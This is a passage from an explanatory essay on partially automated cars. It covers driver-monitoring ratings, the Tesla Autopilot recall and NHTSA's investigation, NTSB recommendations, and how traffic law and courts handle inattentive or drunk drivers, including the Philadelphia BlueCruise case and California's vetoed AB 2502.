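| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
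| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

The overall rating is an unreliable guide to how well a car monitors its driver, so buyers who care about attention need to check the separate ratings. Ford's two systems had the best monitoring ratings of the 14 but were still rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use them with automatic emergency braking switched off. Super Cruise did better overall despite poor monitoring.

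The reminders varied widely. When a test driver looked away and held a foam block in both hands, the Lexus gave visible and audible alerts after four seconds and began slowing down after 16. Seven other systems gave no combined alert of any kind within 15 seconds. Three systems, two from Genesis and one from Lexus, took no emergency action however long the driver ignored the alerts.

The IIHS published Ford's good marks nine days after the Philadelphia crash, and they apply to the same model of car. The Mach-E responded at once when testers covered the driver's face or the camera, but it failed the requirement to detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else. In Philadelphia, the camera's last picture of the driver showed a rectangular object in her left hand, probably her phone. The test did find the relevant weakness, but one failure among several successes hardly affected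 the grade. The test can miss the weakness seen in San Antonio, because the test driver looks away continuously and a car that resets its timer at every brief look up can still do very well.

David Harkey, the IIHS's president, expected rapid improvement. In each category, at least one system had done well, so the technology existed, and he thought some of the fixes would need only a software update. It is hard to tell whether manufacturers have made these fixes, because the IIHS's table still lists the same 14 systems, on cars no newer than model year 2024, and its Tesla results are for software from before the company's December 2023 recall.

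Euro NCAP has given manufacturers a stronger incentive by including driver monitoring in its star rating, which many carmakers advertise. Under the old scheme, alerts for drowsiness and distraction were worth two points, according to Auto Express. Since January 2026, driver monitoring has been worth 25 of the 100 points in the Safe Driving area. A car can earn 5 points each for detecting long distraction, accumulated short glances away from the road and phone use, 4 for detecting impairment such as drowsiness or drunkenness, and 2 each for detecting microsleep, sleep and an unresponsive driver.

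The Euro NCAP protocol's allocations add up to only 7.5 of the 25 points for warning the driver and 17.5 for changing how the car behaves, mostly by making its emergency braking and lane support more sensitive. The protocol gives no points for lockouts. A manufacturer can therefore earn more points by compensating for inattention than by correcting it. Compensating makes sense for ordinary glances away from the road, which people will always make, but it helps less when the car can't recognise the hazard.

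Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car's star rating depends on its weakest area. Five stars require at least 60 percent in Safe Driving in 2026, 70 percent in 2027 and 80 percent after that. If a car has partial automation, the system must also earn at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for sharing control with the driver in Euro NCAP's separate grading of assisted driving. Otherwise the car loses all its driver-engagement points, which are the 25 for monitoring and 5 for the design of its controls.

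Such a car could still score 70 points in Safe Driving. For five stars it would need 60 in 2026 and all 70 in 2027, or 65 in 2027 if it transferred five surplus points from the crash-avoidance tests, as Euro NCAP allows. From 2028 it would need 80, which would put five stars out of reach. During the first two years, a manufacturer with excellent results elsewhere could therefore earn five stars without good monitoring, although ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes continuous eye and head tracking as essential for that rating.

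Manufacturers also learn to pass tests. A Euro NCAP official told Auto Express that everyone in the industry knew the formula for five stars, so the organisation would start varying its test scenarios. ETSC has a more basic objection, that a voluntary rating can't replace a law. A carmaker that sells on price can ignore a four-star rating, but it needs approval to sell a car in the EU. ETSC wants the European Commission to use the 2026 protocols as a model for its next revision of the rules.

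### Recalling two million Teslas

Equipment rules and ratings mainly affect new cars. A recall can also change cars people already own, and when the fault is in the software, the owner doesn't have to visit a garage.

The most important test of this approach began in 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency examined 956 crashes up to August 2023. It set aside 489, because the data were inadequate, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

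- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had turned off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable driver misuse. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that was easy to switch on and inspired confidence.

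NHTSA did not compare the number of crashes with the miles driven, so the number alone can't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than driving by hand. The timing of the crashes is better evidence. In an NHTSA document reproduced by the car news site autoevolution, investigators estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

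Some of those drivers may have been watching the road and waiting for the car to brake, like the people who crashed on Volvo's test track. Better warnings to look up would not have helped them.

NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering every US model with Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged in its defect report that Autopilot's safeguards might be too weak and too inconspicuous to stop drivers misusing it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the five parts of the remedy and the agency's later doubts about some of them.

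| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's later concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could cancel the steering by accident and not realise it | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, after which an accidental turn of the wheel cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on recalled cars, and drivers could change it even while driving |
| Autopilot worked away from motorways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs | None specific to this change |
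| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered its sensitivity |
| Drivers stopped supervising during the journey | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera | None specific to this change |
| Drivers could overlook the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | None specific to this change |

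NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 percent of the cars had the update by the first quarterly report in spring 2024, and nearly 99 percent by the end of 2025. Few recalls that need a mechanic come close to those rates. But the figures only measure how many cars received the software.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another because it doubted that the software update was good enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, including 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on roads with poor grip, and five happened after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. The agency's summary lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

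Twenty crashes in a little over four months prove that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. Even if the recall had halved the crash rate among almost two million cars, NHTSA would still have found crashes.

The agency's own test is more informative. Its engineers compared cars without the update to updated cars whose cabin camera they had covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. A driver could therefore easily get around the update by taping over the lens. Ford had already prevented this, since its cars responded immediately to a covered lens in the IIHS's test. The agency's comparison doesn't show how much the update helped when the camera was working.

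NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of miles driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the update, and the number of warnings, strikeouts and suspensions. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. Investigators could use the mileage to calculate crash rates before and after the update. A difference in those rates might not be due to the update alone, because drivers who install an update promptly may differ from those who don't, and Tesla was releasing other software improvements at the same time. NHTSA asked why two of those improvements, which addressed similar crashes, had not been part of the recall.

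More than two and a half years later, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. That stage often comes before a recall.

The Autopilot recall led Tesla to give nearly all its American customers new warnings and a new penalty within months. But the recall came only after more than two years of investigation, and Tesla designed the remedy. NHTSA could criticise the remedy but had no fixed standard to measure it against.

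### Why the United States has no standard

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. A manufacturer can sell a partly automated car there without showing how quickly the car detects a distracted driver, or that it does so at all. NHTSA can intervene if it finds a safety defect, but it has to show case by case that a company's monitoring is inadequate, usually after people have crashed.

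The NTSB, which can't issue binding rules, has been asking NHTSA since 2020 to develop a driver-monitoring standard with SAE International and then make it compulsory. The first request followed the fatal crash in Mountain View. NHTSA replied that it was continuing its research. In 2022, it put driver monitoring on a five- and ten-year plan for its consumer ratings. The NTSB answered that such systems were "far from novel technologies" and that other countries already rated them. By July 2025, NHTSA was reporting that SAE International had shown little interest and that NHTSA had the expertise to write a standard alone. It presented some early research results that November.

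The two Ford crashes led the NTSB to try again in March 2026 with six new recommendations. In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines on partial automation that cover driver engagement, complacency, misuse, maximum speeds and the use of other safety systems alongside it |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring in all new partly automated cars that warns about accumulated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep looks away short |
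| NHTSA | Require these cars to record driver alerts, system faults, and whether the automation was available or refused to switch on |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes that it has to report |
| Ford | Give its new cars monitoring with the same three abilities |
| Ford | Keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit |

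The NTSB based its recommendations on monitoring closely on what went wrong in San Antonio and Philadelphia. They don't mention lockouts or set time limits, so NHTSA would still have to decide how many seconds a driver may look away. The NTSB also repeated an older request that all new cars have equipment that detects a drunk driver and prevents or limits driving.

NHTSA missed Congress's deadline for requiring technology against drunk and other impaired driving in new cars. On distraction, the 2021 infrastructure act has led to research but not yet to a rule. NHTSA can set demanding standards when it decides to. For example, its recent standard for automatic emergency braking covers stationary vehicles in conditions like those of the two Ford crashes.

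Manufacturers have been somewhat more responsive. The NTSB asked six of them to find a better way to judge attention than steering torque, and it considers five of the replies acceptable. Ford was not one of the six because it did not sell partly automated cars at the time, but the NTSB credits it with using a camera as well as torque. These improvements were voluntary, so each company decided how good its monitoring had to be.

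Without better records, NHTSA will also struggle to find the worst systems. Manufacturers have to report certain crashes that involve partial automation, but only if they know about them. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a post on a message board and of the other from the NTSB. Its cars sent data to the company, but the data didn't show whether the airbags had gone off. A manufacturer whose cars report crashes automatically will seem to have more crashes, and NHTSA may investigate it but not a competitor that knows about fewer of its own.

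The crashed cars' records were incomplete too. The main automation module in the San Antonio car did not record the crash, and the one in Philadelphia kept only the last two seconds before impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise had been on in each car. In 2022, the EU began requiring new models to record the state of their safety systems before a crash. NHTSA had planned to propose a similar rule for partly automated cars, but dropped the plan in 2025.

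## Punishing inattentive drivers under traffic law

Traffic law applies to the person in the driver's seat, who is still the driver under partial automation, whereas equipment rules, ratings and recalls apply to manufacturers. Courts have long punished drivers whose inattention kills someone. The law also punishes speeding and drink-driving when nothing has gone wrong, but it is much harder to punish drivers in that situation for failing to watch the road.

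### How speeding and drink-driving law works

In California, it is an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more, even if the driver makes no mistakes and hurts nobody. The penalty generally depends on how many convictions the driver has had in the past ten years, according to *AB 2502* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a bill on drink-driving with automation engaged. Injuring someone is a separate offence. Killing someone through gross negligence while drunk carries four, six or ten years in prison, or 15 years to life for drivers with certain earlier convictions.

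Police try to catch drunk drivers before they crash. CBS News' *California toughens DUI laws with new penalties, longer license revocations* reports that the state's highway patrol had made more than 50,900 drunk-driving arrests in 2026 by late September and had run sobriety checkpoints.

Speeding law works in much the same way. A device measures whether the driver has exceeded a fixed limit, and the penalties start small and rise. In Britain, a driver caught speeding typically pays £100 and gets three points on their licence, and 12 points within three years normally bring a ban of at least six months. Holding a phone while driving brings a £200 fine and six points, so two offences are enough for a ban.

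Penalties that rise with each offence depend on good records of earlier convictions. In September 2026, California's governor signed four bills against repeat drink-drivers. One lets prosecutors charge a third offence within ten years as a felony; previously they had to wait for a fourth, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws; advocates want more*. But two of the four laws will not take effect until 2031, because the state has no adequate central system for tracking convictions, according to Streetsblog California's *Newsom Signs Bi-Partisan Package of New DUI Laws* (2026). A law that punished repeated inattention would need such a system too.

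Failing to supervise a partly automated car fits this model badly.

| | What the law can measure | How long the evidence lasts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Speed against a posted limit | As long as the driver keeps speeding | Police or a roadside camera |
| Drink-driving | Alcohol in breath or blood | Hours | Police with a breath test |
| Holding a phone | A phone in the hand | Seconds to minutes | Police or a roadside camera |
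| Failing to supervise | No agreed legal limit | Often a few seconds | Usually only the car |

### When a penalty deters

Deterrence theory, which goes back to the 18th-century reformer Cesare Beccaria, holds that the threat of punishment prevents offences to the extent that punishment is likely, severe and quick. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker expressed the idea mathematically by treating offenders as people who weigh the benefit of an offence against the expected punishment.

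Suppose that using a phone on a trip is worth $1 to a driver, and the fine is $500. A purely calculating driver will leave the phone alone only if the expected fine, which is $500 times the chance of getting caught, exceeds $1. That chance must therefore be greater than 1 in 500. If the police catch only one such trip in 5,000, the fine has to exceed $5,000 to deter the driver.

If the chance of a fine is 1 in 500 per trip, someone who makes 500 trips a year and uses a phone on all of them would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one fine that year.

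Mistaken fines weaken the deterrent, because a driver who may be fined anyway has less reason to stay attentive. If *q* is the chance that an attentive driver is fined, using the phone raises that chance by only *p* − *q*, so the fine deters phone use only if (*p* − *q*) × $500 exceeds $1. With one mistaken fine in 1,000 trips, the police would have to catch more than three phone users in 1,000, instead of more than two.

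Real drivers don't know *p*, so they guess it from how often they see police, what happens to their friends and whether they have been fined themselves. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, finds much better evidence that the certainty of being caught prevents crime than that harsher sentences do. In Becker's formula, by contrast, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of getting caught. The speed of punishment matters too, and a car can impose a lockout on the same trip, while a fine may arrive weeks later.

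The formula also assumes that the driver is making a choice, so it describes texting fairly well but not mind-wandering.

### What enforcement has achieved on ordinary roads

Random breath testing shows how much the certainty of being caught matters. Australian police can stop and breath-test any driver without first suspecting them of drinking. When New South Wales introduced this in December 1982, police carried out nearly a million tests in the first year, about one for every three licensed drivers. Drivers who felt sober enough not to attract police attention could no longer count on avoiding a test.

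In 2009, Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa combined 40 studies of drink-driving checkpoints and estimated that they reduce alcohol-related crashes by at least 17 percent. Many checkpoint programmes were heavily publicised, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tests from that of the publicity. This hardly matters for deterrence, because publicity works by making people think a test is likely, but it would matter to a government that hoped to advertise without testing.

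The best-known summary of research on speed cameras is a 2010 Cochrane review, in which Wilson and colleagues assessed 35 studies. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8 to 49 percent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 percent. The range is wide partly because the studies varied in quality. Authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places would have improved by chance even without cameras. But all the studies that measured crashes found a reduction, so it is fairly certain that cameras reduce crashes.

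Drivers also brake for a speed camera and speed up again after it. Some countries therefore use pairs of cameras that measure average speed over several miles. Euro NCAP's running total of short glances away from the road works similarly, since a driver can't reset it by looking back for an instant.

In 2019, New South Wales tested cameras that photograph drivers from above through the windscreen to detect phone use. Software picked out likely offenders, and people checked the images. The trial covered about 8.5 million vehicles and found more than 100,000 drivers using a phone, roughly one in 85. Penalties of 344 Australian dollars and five licence points began in March 2020, and the share of drivers caught later fell to a fraction of the original rate.

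This is good evidence that drivers stopped holding phones where a camera could photograph them. The evidence on crashes is much weaker. The state's widely quoted estimate that the cameras would prevent about 100 fatal and serious crashes over five years came from a model made before the fines began. The pandemic changed traffic within weeks of the first fines, so a simple comparison of crashes before and after is unreliable.

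A ban may achieve little without a good way to catch offenders. In 2010, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the IIHS, compared insurance claims in four US states before and after they banned texting at the wheel. Claims did not fall relative to neighbouring states, and in most of the four they rose slightly. The institute suggested that drivers kept texting but held their phones lower, out of sight of the police, and so looked further from the road. Hiding a phone this way is less effective against cameras with a view into the car from above.

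Some measures physically prevent an offence instead of deterring it. An ignition interlock is a breath tester that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. California has extended its interlock programme for drink-driving offenders to 2033, according to Insurance Journal's *New Laws Impacting California Drivers in 2026* (2025). A 2011 review by Elder and colleagues, covering 15 studies, found that drivers with an interlock were typically about two-thirds less likely to be arrested again for drink-driving. After the device was removed, they reoffended about as often as comparable drivers who had never had one. Court-ordered attention monitoring for convicted drivers might well have the same limitation, improving their behaviour only while it is installed.

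### Why inattention is harder to police

Alcohol stays in the blood for hours. After the Philadelphia crash, the Ford driver refused a police blood test, but the hospital took a sample about three and a half hours after the impact. The NTSB reports that the serum, the liquid part of the blood, contained 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre. Serum contains roughly 15 percent more alcohol than whole blood, so the result corresponds to a blood level of about 0.11. The body removes around 0.015 an hour, which suggests a level of about 0.16 at the time of the crash, if the driver had finished absorbing the alcohol by then.

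A forensic toxicologist similarly calculated 0.15 for the court, according to Fox 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2*. The defence lawyer objected that such estimates involve many assumptions. Police obtained a second sample with a warrant, and it measured 0.078, but the available reports don't give the time it was taken. Both sides still have chemical evidence to argue about, whereas there is no record of where a driver was looking unless the car makes one.

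Police can't test for inattention at the roadside, because almost any driver becomes attentive once pulled over. A roadside camera captures a single moment, so a photograph of a driver looking down could show a half-second glance at the speedometer or the middle of a ten-second look at a message. Police can no longer treat hands off the wheel as a sign of inattention in a car with hands-free automation, and the user of a car with conditional automation may lawfully be reading a book.

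A German case shows how courts decide without a fixed limit on how long a driver may look away. A Tesla driver was steering by hand in the rain when he used the central touchscreen to adjust his wipers and came off the road. In 2020, the higher regional court in Karlsruhe upheld a €200 fine and a one-month driving ban. It treated the built-in screen as an electronic device under the same rule that covers phones, which allows drivers to operate one only if a short look, suited to the conditions, is enough. The rule sensibly requires more care in heavy rain than on an empty road, but drivers can't tell from it how many seconds are too many. The crash showed that this driver had looked away for too long, which a police officer would have had trouble proving without it.

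Even with a limit in seconds, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as one offence. *Ideal enforcement*, an essay on automation and policing, asks whether a motorist who speeds for two 20-minute periods within an hour has broken the law once, twice or forty times. The question matters little when police check only occasionally, since an officer normally writes one ticket, but continuous monitoring would require a rule for counting offences. The San Antonio driver looked at his screen three times in the last five seconds, which could count as three offences, one or, because each look was short, none.

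Police have more success with extreme behaviour that lasts long enough for somebody to notice. In 2017, a motorist on Britain's M1 filmed a man sitting in the passenger seat of his Tesla with Autopilot on and nobody behind the wheel. The man pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, and in 2018 a court banned him from driving for 18 months and ordered him to do 100 hours of unpaid work.

In December 2022, police in Bavaria followed a Tesla for about 15 minutes at 110 km/h while its driver ignored their signals, apparently asleep. They reported finding a steering-wheel weight of the kind people use to defeat the hands-on check, and opened a criminal investigation. In China, a drunk man switched on assisted driving, used a device to get around its monitoring, and moved to the passenger seat to sleep. He was convicted of dangerous driving, and the Supreme People's Court has published the case as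 guidance for other judges.

These three faced legal action without having hurt anyone, so existing offences can be used to punish drivers who fail to supervise. An empty driver's seat is easy to prove, and so is a weight on the wheel. The weight also shows that the driver meant to avoid supervising, which removes most doubt about an innocent lapse. Lawmakers could ban the sale and use of such devices without deciding how long a driver may look away. But the ordinary offender, who reads messages in short bursts and looks up at every chime, is almost impossible to spot from outside the car.

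### Fining drivers on the car's evidence

The car itself could make inattentive drivers much more likely to be detected. Manufacturers already collect some of the necessary data. The NTSB reports that one of Ford's data programmes was designed to record where the driver was looking and when the car issued a distraction alert, along with the speed, date and time. Cars sent these records to Ford wirelessly if the owner had consented.

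Fining drivers for every alert, however, would be absurd. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, the 14 people who borrowed Teslas set off 3,858 alerts in a month. At $500 per alert, they would have owed an average of nearly $138,000 each, often for alerts that came while they were already holding the wheel.

Camera-based monitoring would produce fewer false alerts, but still too many to base fines on. Euro NCAP's indicative target for long distraction allows one false alert per 20 hours of driving. At that rate, someone who drives 300 hours a year would get 15 false alerts and, at $500 each, $7,500 in undeserved fines.

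A more sensible rule would punish only drivers who ignore every warning until the car begins an emergency stop. Euro NCAP suggests no more than one false detection of an unresponsive driver in 1,000 hours. Among a million people driving 300 hours a year, that would allow up to 300,000 false detections a year, but an attentive driver would normally respond to the final warning and prevent the stop. Somebody would have to review the remaining cases, because a driver who has had a stroke may also fail to respond. The rule would punish relatively few people and, like some lockouts, would miss anyone who looks up at each alert.

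*Ideal enforcement* distinguishes perfect enforcement, which catches every violation, from ideal enforcement, which is best for society once its harms are counted. Those harms include constant surveillance, potential abuse, and people giving up responsibility because they rely on the technology. Fining drivers for inattention that a camera detects could also make the roads more dangerous if it led them to avoid monitoring. Drivers accept a camera in the car partly because it only warns them. If it could also report them to the police, more of them would tape over the lens, switch off the distraction warnings or buy a car that watches them less closely.

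EU law largely prevents mandatory monitoring from being used to punish inattentive drivers. The required distraction and drowsiness warning systems may record and keep only the data they need to work, and only within a closed loop. The data must be deleted immediately after processing, and third parties may never have access to it. The police therefore can't obtain a history of a driver's glances that the car has had to delete.

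A text from the Council of the EU bars distraction warning systems from identifying the driver, which also limits the data's value as evidence. A version of the drowsiness rules published by the Austrian Parliament similarly requires drowsiness warning systems to work without biometric information, including facial recognition. Police would need other evidence of who was driving, though they could often get it.

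According to EU rules published on EUR-Lex, crash recorders are meant to provide more accurate accident data so that countries can analyse road safety and judge whether particular measures work. The recorders store information from around the time of a collision, so they are useless for finding inattentive drivers who have not crashed.

These restrictions apply to equipment that EU law makes compulsory. Monitoring that a carmaker adds for its own partial automation comes under general data-protection law, which is less strict but still requires a legal basis for keeping and sharing personal data. A government would probably need new legislation to use this data for routine fines.

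Germany has a narrower solution for conditional automation. Its road traffic act requires the car to store the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, and the authorities that punish traffic offences can request this record. Drivers may look away only while the system is in control, and the record shows who was supposed to be driving without storing images of the driver's face. For a partly automated car, such a record would prove that the driver had a duty to watch the road, but not that they had neglected it.

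### California's attempt to define "driving"

A drunk person might believe they aren't driving if the car is steering itself. In 2018, a Tesla driver passed out on San Francisco's Bay Bridge with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. When he woke up, he told the highway patrol that the car was on Autopilot, so he wasn't driving drunk.

California's statutes make it illegal "to drive a vehicle" while drunk but don't define driving for this purpose. According to the Senate committee, the courts require deliberate movement of the vehicle, however slight, and even a drunk passenger who grabs the wheel can count as driving. The committee thought that someone in the driver's seat who steers, accelerates or does anything else intentional to move an automated car would probably be driving too. Proving that someone was driving would be much harder if they rode in the back of a fully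 autonomous car and didn't touch the controls.

Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 2502 to remove the doubt (CalMatters, *AB 2502*, 2026). Her original version stated that driving includes deliberately moving a vehicle with Level 0, 1, 2 or 3 automation. The Senate replaced the levels with "driver support features" that require a person to supervise the car, and specified that these include features that ask the person to take over. Nobody submitted arguments against the bill. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, and the Assembly then accepted the Senate's changes 79 to 0.

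Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2026, two days after he signed the four other drink-driving bills. He agreed with its aim but objected that terms such as "driver support features" were undefined, and that officers, prosecutors and courts might have to resolve complicated questions about a car's software before they could prove a drunk person was driving. He also pointed out that the incident behind the bill had ended in a conviction under existing law. He asked legislators to return in 2027 with a broader framework that covers different technologies and offences.

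The objection to the wording is sound. SAE International's chart uses "driver support features" for Levels 0 to 2, but the bill also used the term for Level 3, and a defence lawyer could have exploited the difference. The first version was clearer because it named the levels, but prosecutors would still have had to prove a car's level, which depends on what its manufacturer intended.

The veto therefore doesn't legalise supervising a partly automated car while drunk. An Assembly committee had already doubted that the bill would send any more people to prison, since police probably enforce the law regardless of automation. But the bill would have stated plainly that the law applies to these drivers, which might have corrected their beliefs before they set off. This could have deterred some of them, because the threat of a penalty can't influence someone who thinks the law doesn't apply to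 them.

AB 2502 would have applied to intoxicated drivers, whose impairment police can already measure, but not to sober drivers who text or fall asleep.

### Punishment after somebody has died

When a driver's inattention causes a death, prosecutors can ask whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash, so they do not need a rule setting how many seconds a driver may look away. The investigation may also uncover evidence that no roadside check could.

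In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car to drive itself but employed a safety driver to intervene if it failed. The police concluded that the safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car.

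Both drivers faced homicide charges. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, a 2023 JURIST commentary by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, reports that the Uber driver pleaded guilty to a lesser felony and the Tesla driver pleaded no contest. Neither went to jail. Prosecutors held each driver responsible for driving safely while automation controlled the steering, brakes and speed. Widen and Koopman suggest that automation complacency may have counted in the drivers' favour at sentencing, although it did not prevent the prosecutions.

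Inattentive drivers can get far heavier sentences when no automation is involved. A lorry driver got 12 years in prison for a 2024 crash on the Pennsylvania Turnpike in which he was distracted by his phone (Valenti, 2026, *FedEx truck driver sentenced in distracted-driving crash that killed Baldwin father, his 2 children*). The comparison can't show that courts are more lenient when a car is partly automated, because the crashes, the charges and the states' sentencing laws all differed.

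The Philadelphia case involves alcohol, speed, a phone and hands-free automation. Six months after the crash, the driver turned herself in to face charges that included homicide by vehicle and drunken driving, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman who used hands-free driving system in fatal DUI crash on I-95* (2024). The state police said that partially automated technology should never "be left alone to perform the driving tasks", as quoted in ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E*. A judge later allowed every charge to proceed except one of tampering with evidence. The case was still pending in March 2026, with no trial date (Newsday, 2026).

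Data from the car play an unusually large part in the prosecution. At the hearing, a police corporal showed a picture the car's camera took two seconds before the crash, and testified that the driver appeared to be holding and looking at her phone. Police could not get into the phone because somebody had put it into "lost mode", and the tampering charge failed because they could not prove who had done it.

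But the same monitoring system classified her as attentive with high confidence, which the defence could use. The prosecution would then have to explain why the jury should trust the picture over the software's classification. It could cite the NTSB's experiment, in which the system also misclassified a volunteer's looks at a phone as looks through the windscreen. Without such a test, the classification might have seemed like strong evidence of innocence.

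Courts may also misunderstand the technology. BlueCruise needs some force on the wheel only when the driver switches on its hands-free mode, but Fox 29 reports the corporal as saying that both hands must be on the wheel for the hands-free system to work. Investigators can't easily check such details themselves. They depended on Ford for the data, and even Ford needed a special tool from the supplier to read the monitoring module.

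The defence has also questioned what caused the deaths. The defence lawyer noted that Pennsylvania's law on drink-driving homicide requires the drunkenness to have caused the death, and raised the possibility that a driving system had failed, according to a report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Drunk Driver Charged With Homicide, Defense Will Blame the Car*. BlueCruise did fail to brake for the stopped cars, but it was designed to leave that hazard to the driver. The prosecution can also point to her speed, 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A speed camera could have recorded that offence without evidence about her attention. California recently authorised such cameras for highway roadworks, according to Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2025).

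Prosecuting drivers whose inattention kills someone is unlikely to deter many people from looking at a phone, whatever the outcome. Suppose that doing so on one trip carries a one in three million chance of killing somebody, and that a 12-year sentence always follows. The expected punishment is then about two minutes in prison per trip. Drivers who trust their automation will think the risk is even lower. They also face some danger of dying in the same crash, and if that doesn't stop them, a remote chance of prison probably won't either.

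A modest fine that drivers expect to receive is likely to deter inattention better than a rare prison sentence. Few people know anyone who has gone to prison for looking at a phone while driving, but if one trip in 500 led to a fine, most would soon know somebody who had paid one. Courts still have other reasons to punish drivers who kill someone, including justice for the victims and keeping dangerous drivers off the road.

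## Whether the driver or the manufacturer should bear the blame

A court that convicts a driver over a fatal crash publicly declares that the driver was to blame. If the car was partially automated, the driver may be only partly to blame, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails and the manufacturer chose to sell a car that requires them to do so.

### A real chance to intervene

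In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) asked who should be held responsible for crashes of cars that drive at least as safely as the average person. One option they consider is to require users to watch the road and intervene, and to blame them when they don't.

1. A duty to intervene is worth having if it prevents crashes. If automation cut deaths by 15 percent and watchful users cut them by another 15 percent, users would seem morally obliged to watch.
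2. When the state blames someone for a death, it makes a public claim about that person, and the claim has to be true.
3. The claim that a user caused a death through inattention is true only if the user could have foreseen the danger and prevented it.
4. If people typically lack the attention span or the speed to do this, the claim is false, and the state defames the users it convicts.
5. The duty is therefore legitimate only while users have a real chance to fulfil it.

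Experiments are needed to determine whether drivers have a chance to prevent a crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubted that they do in very safe cars. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, so the user of a safer car might have to stay alert for a danger that arises once in 2 million kilometres, which is more than 130 years of driving at 15,000 kilometres a year.

Partly automated cars need help far more often, which weakens the argument, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves accept a duty to intervene as an interim solution while the technology develops. Most of the drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle, so they evidently had a real chance of doing so. But nearly all of those who hit it were watching the road, and it is hard to say what they should have done differently. The philosophers don't specify how good a driver's chance must be before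 failure deserves blame.

Their argument also gives governments a moral reason to require driver monitoring. A timely warning can give drivers a chance to intervene that they would not otherwise have had, which makes it fairer to punish those who ignore the warning.

### Sharing the cost without the blame

Victims need compensation even when nobody deserves punishment. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore consider a system in which users have no duty to intervene but still pay for crashes, because they chose to put other people at risk. In the version they prefer, all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage, and nobody faces criminal charges as long as the car is well maintained and nobody has tampered with it.

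Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject a second version, in which the person whose car crashes is solely responsible, because that person did the same as every other user and was unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that luck can affect blame. In his view, a careless driver who kills a child is much more blameworthy than an equally careless one who encounters no child, while a driver without fault is not to blame at all. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, since merely using a car endangers others. Bad luck could then turn the most trivial fault into a grave one on Nagel's view, which they consider absurd.

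Shared insurance suits a car that nobody has to watch. With partly automated cars, attentive and careless drivers would pay the same, so shared insurance could compensate victims, but other rules would be needed to keep drivers attentive.

### A wandering mind and a text message

Suppose two drivers of partly automated cars each hit a stationary lorry. The first had watched her car drive faultlessly for an hour, and her mind had wandered while her eyes stayed on the road. The second was texting.

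The second driver had a real chance to prevent the crash by leaving the phone alone. The same goes for a drunk driver, even one too impaired to react when the lorry appeared, because he caused his own incapacity. Philosophers trace his responsibility back to the decision to drink and then drive. Complacency may explain why either driver felt safe, but both could still have chosen differently.

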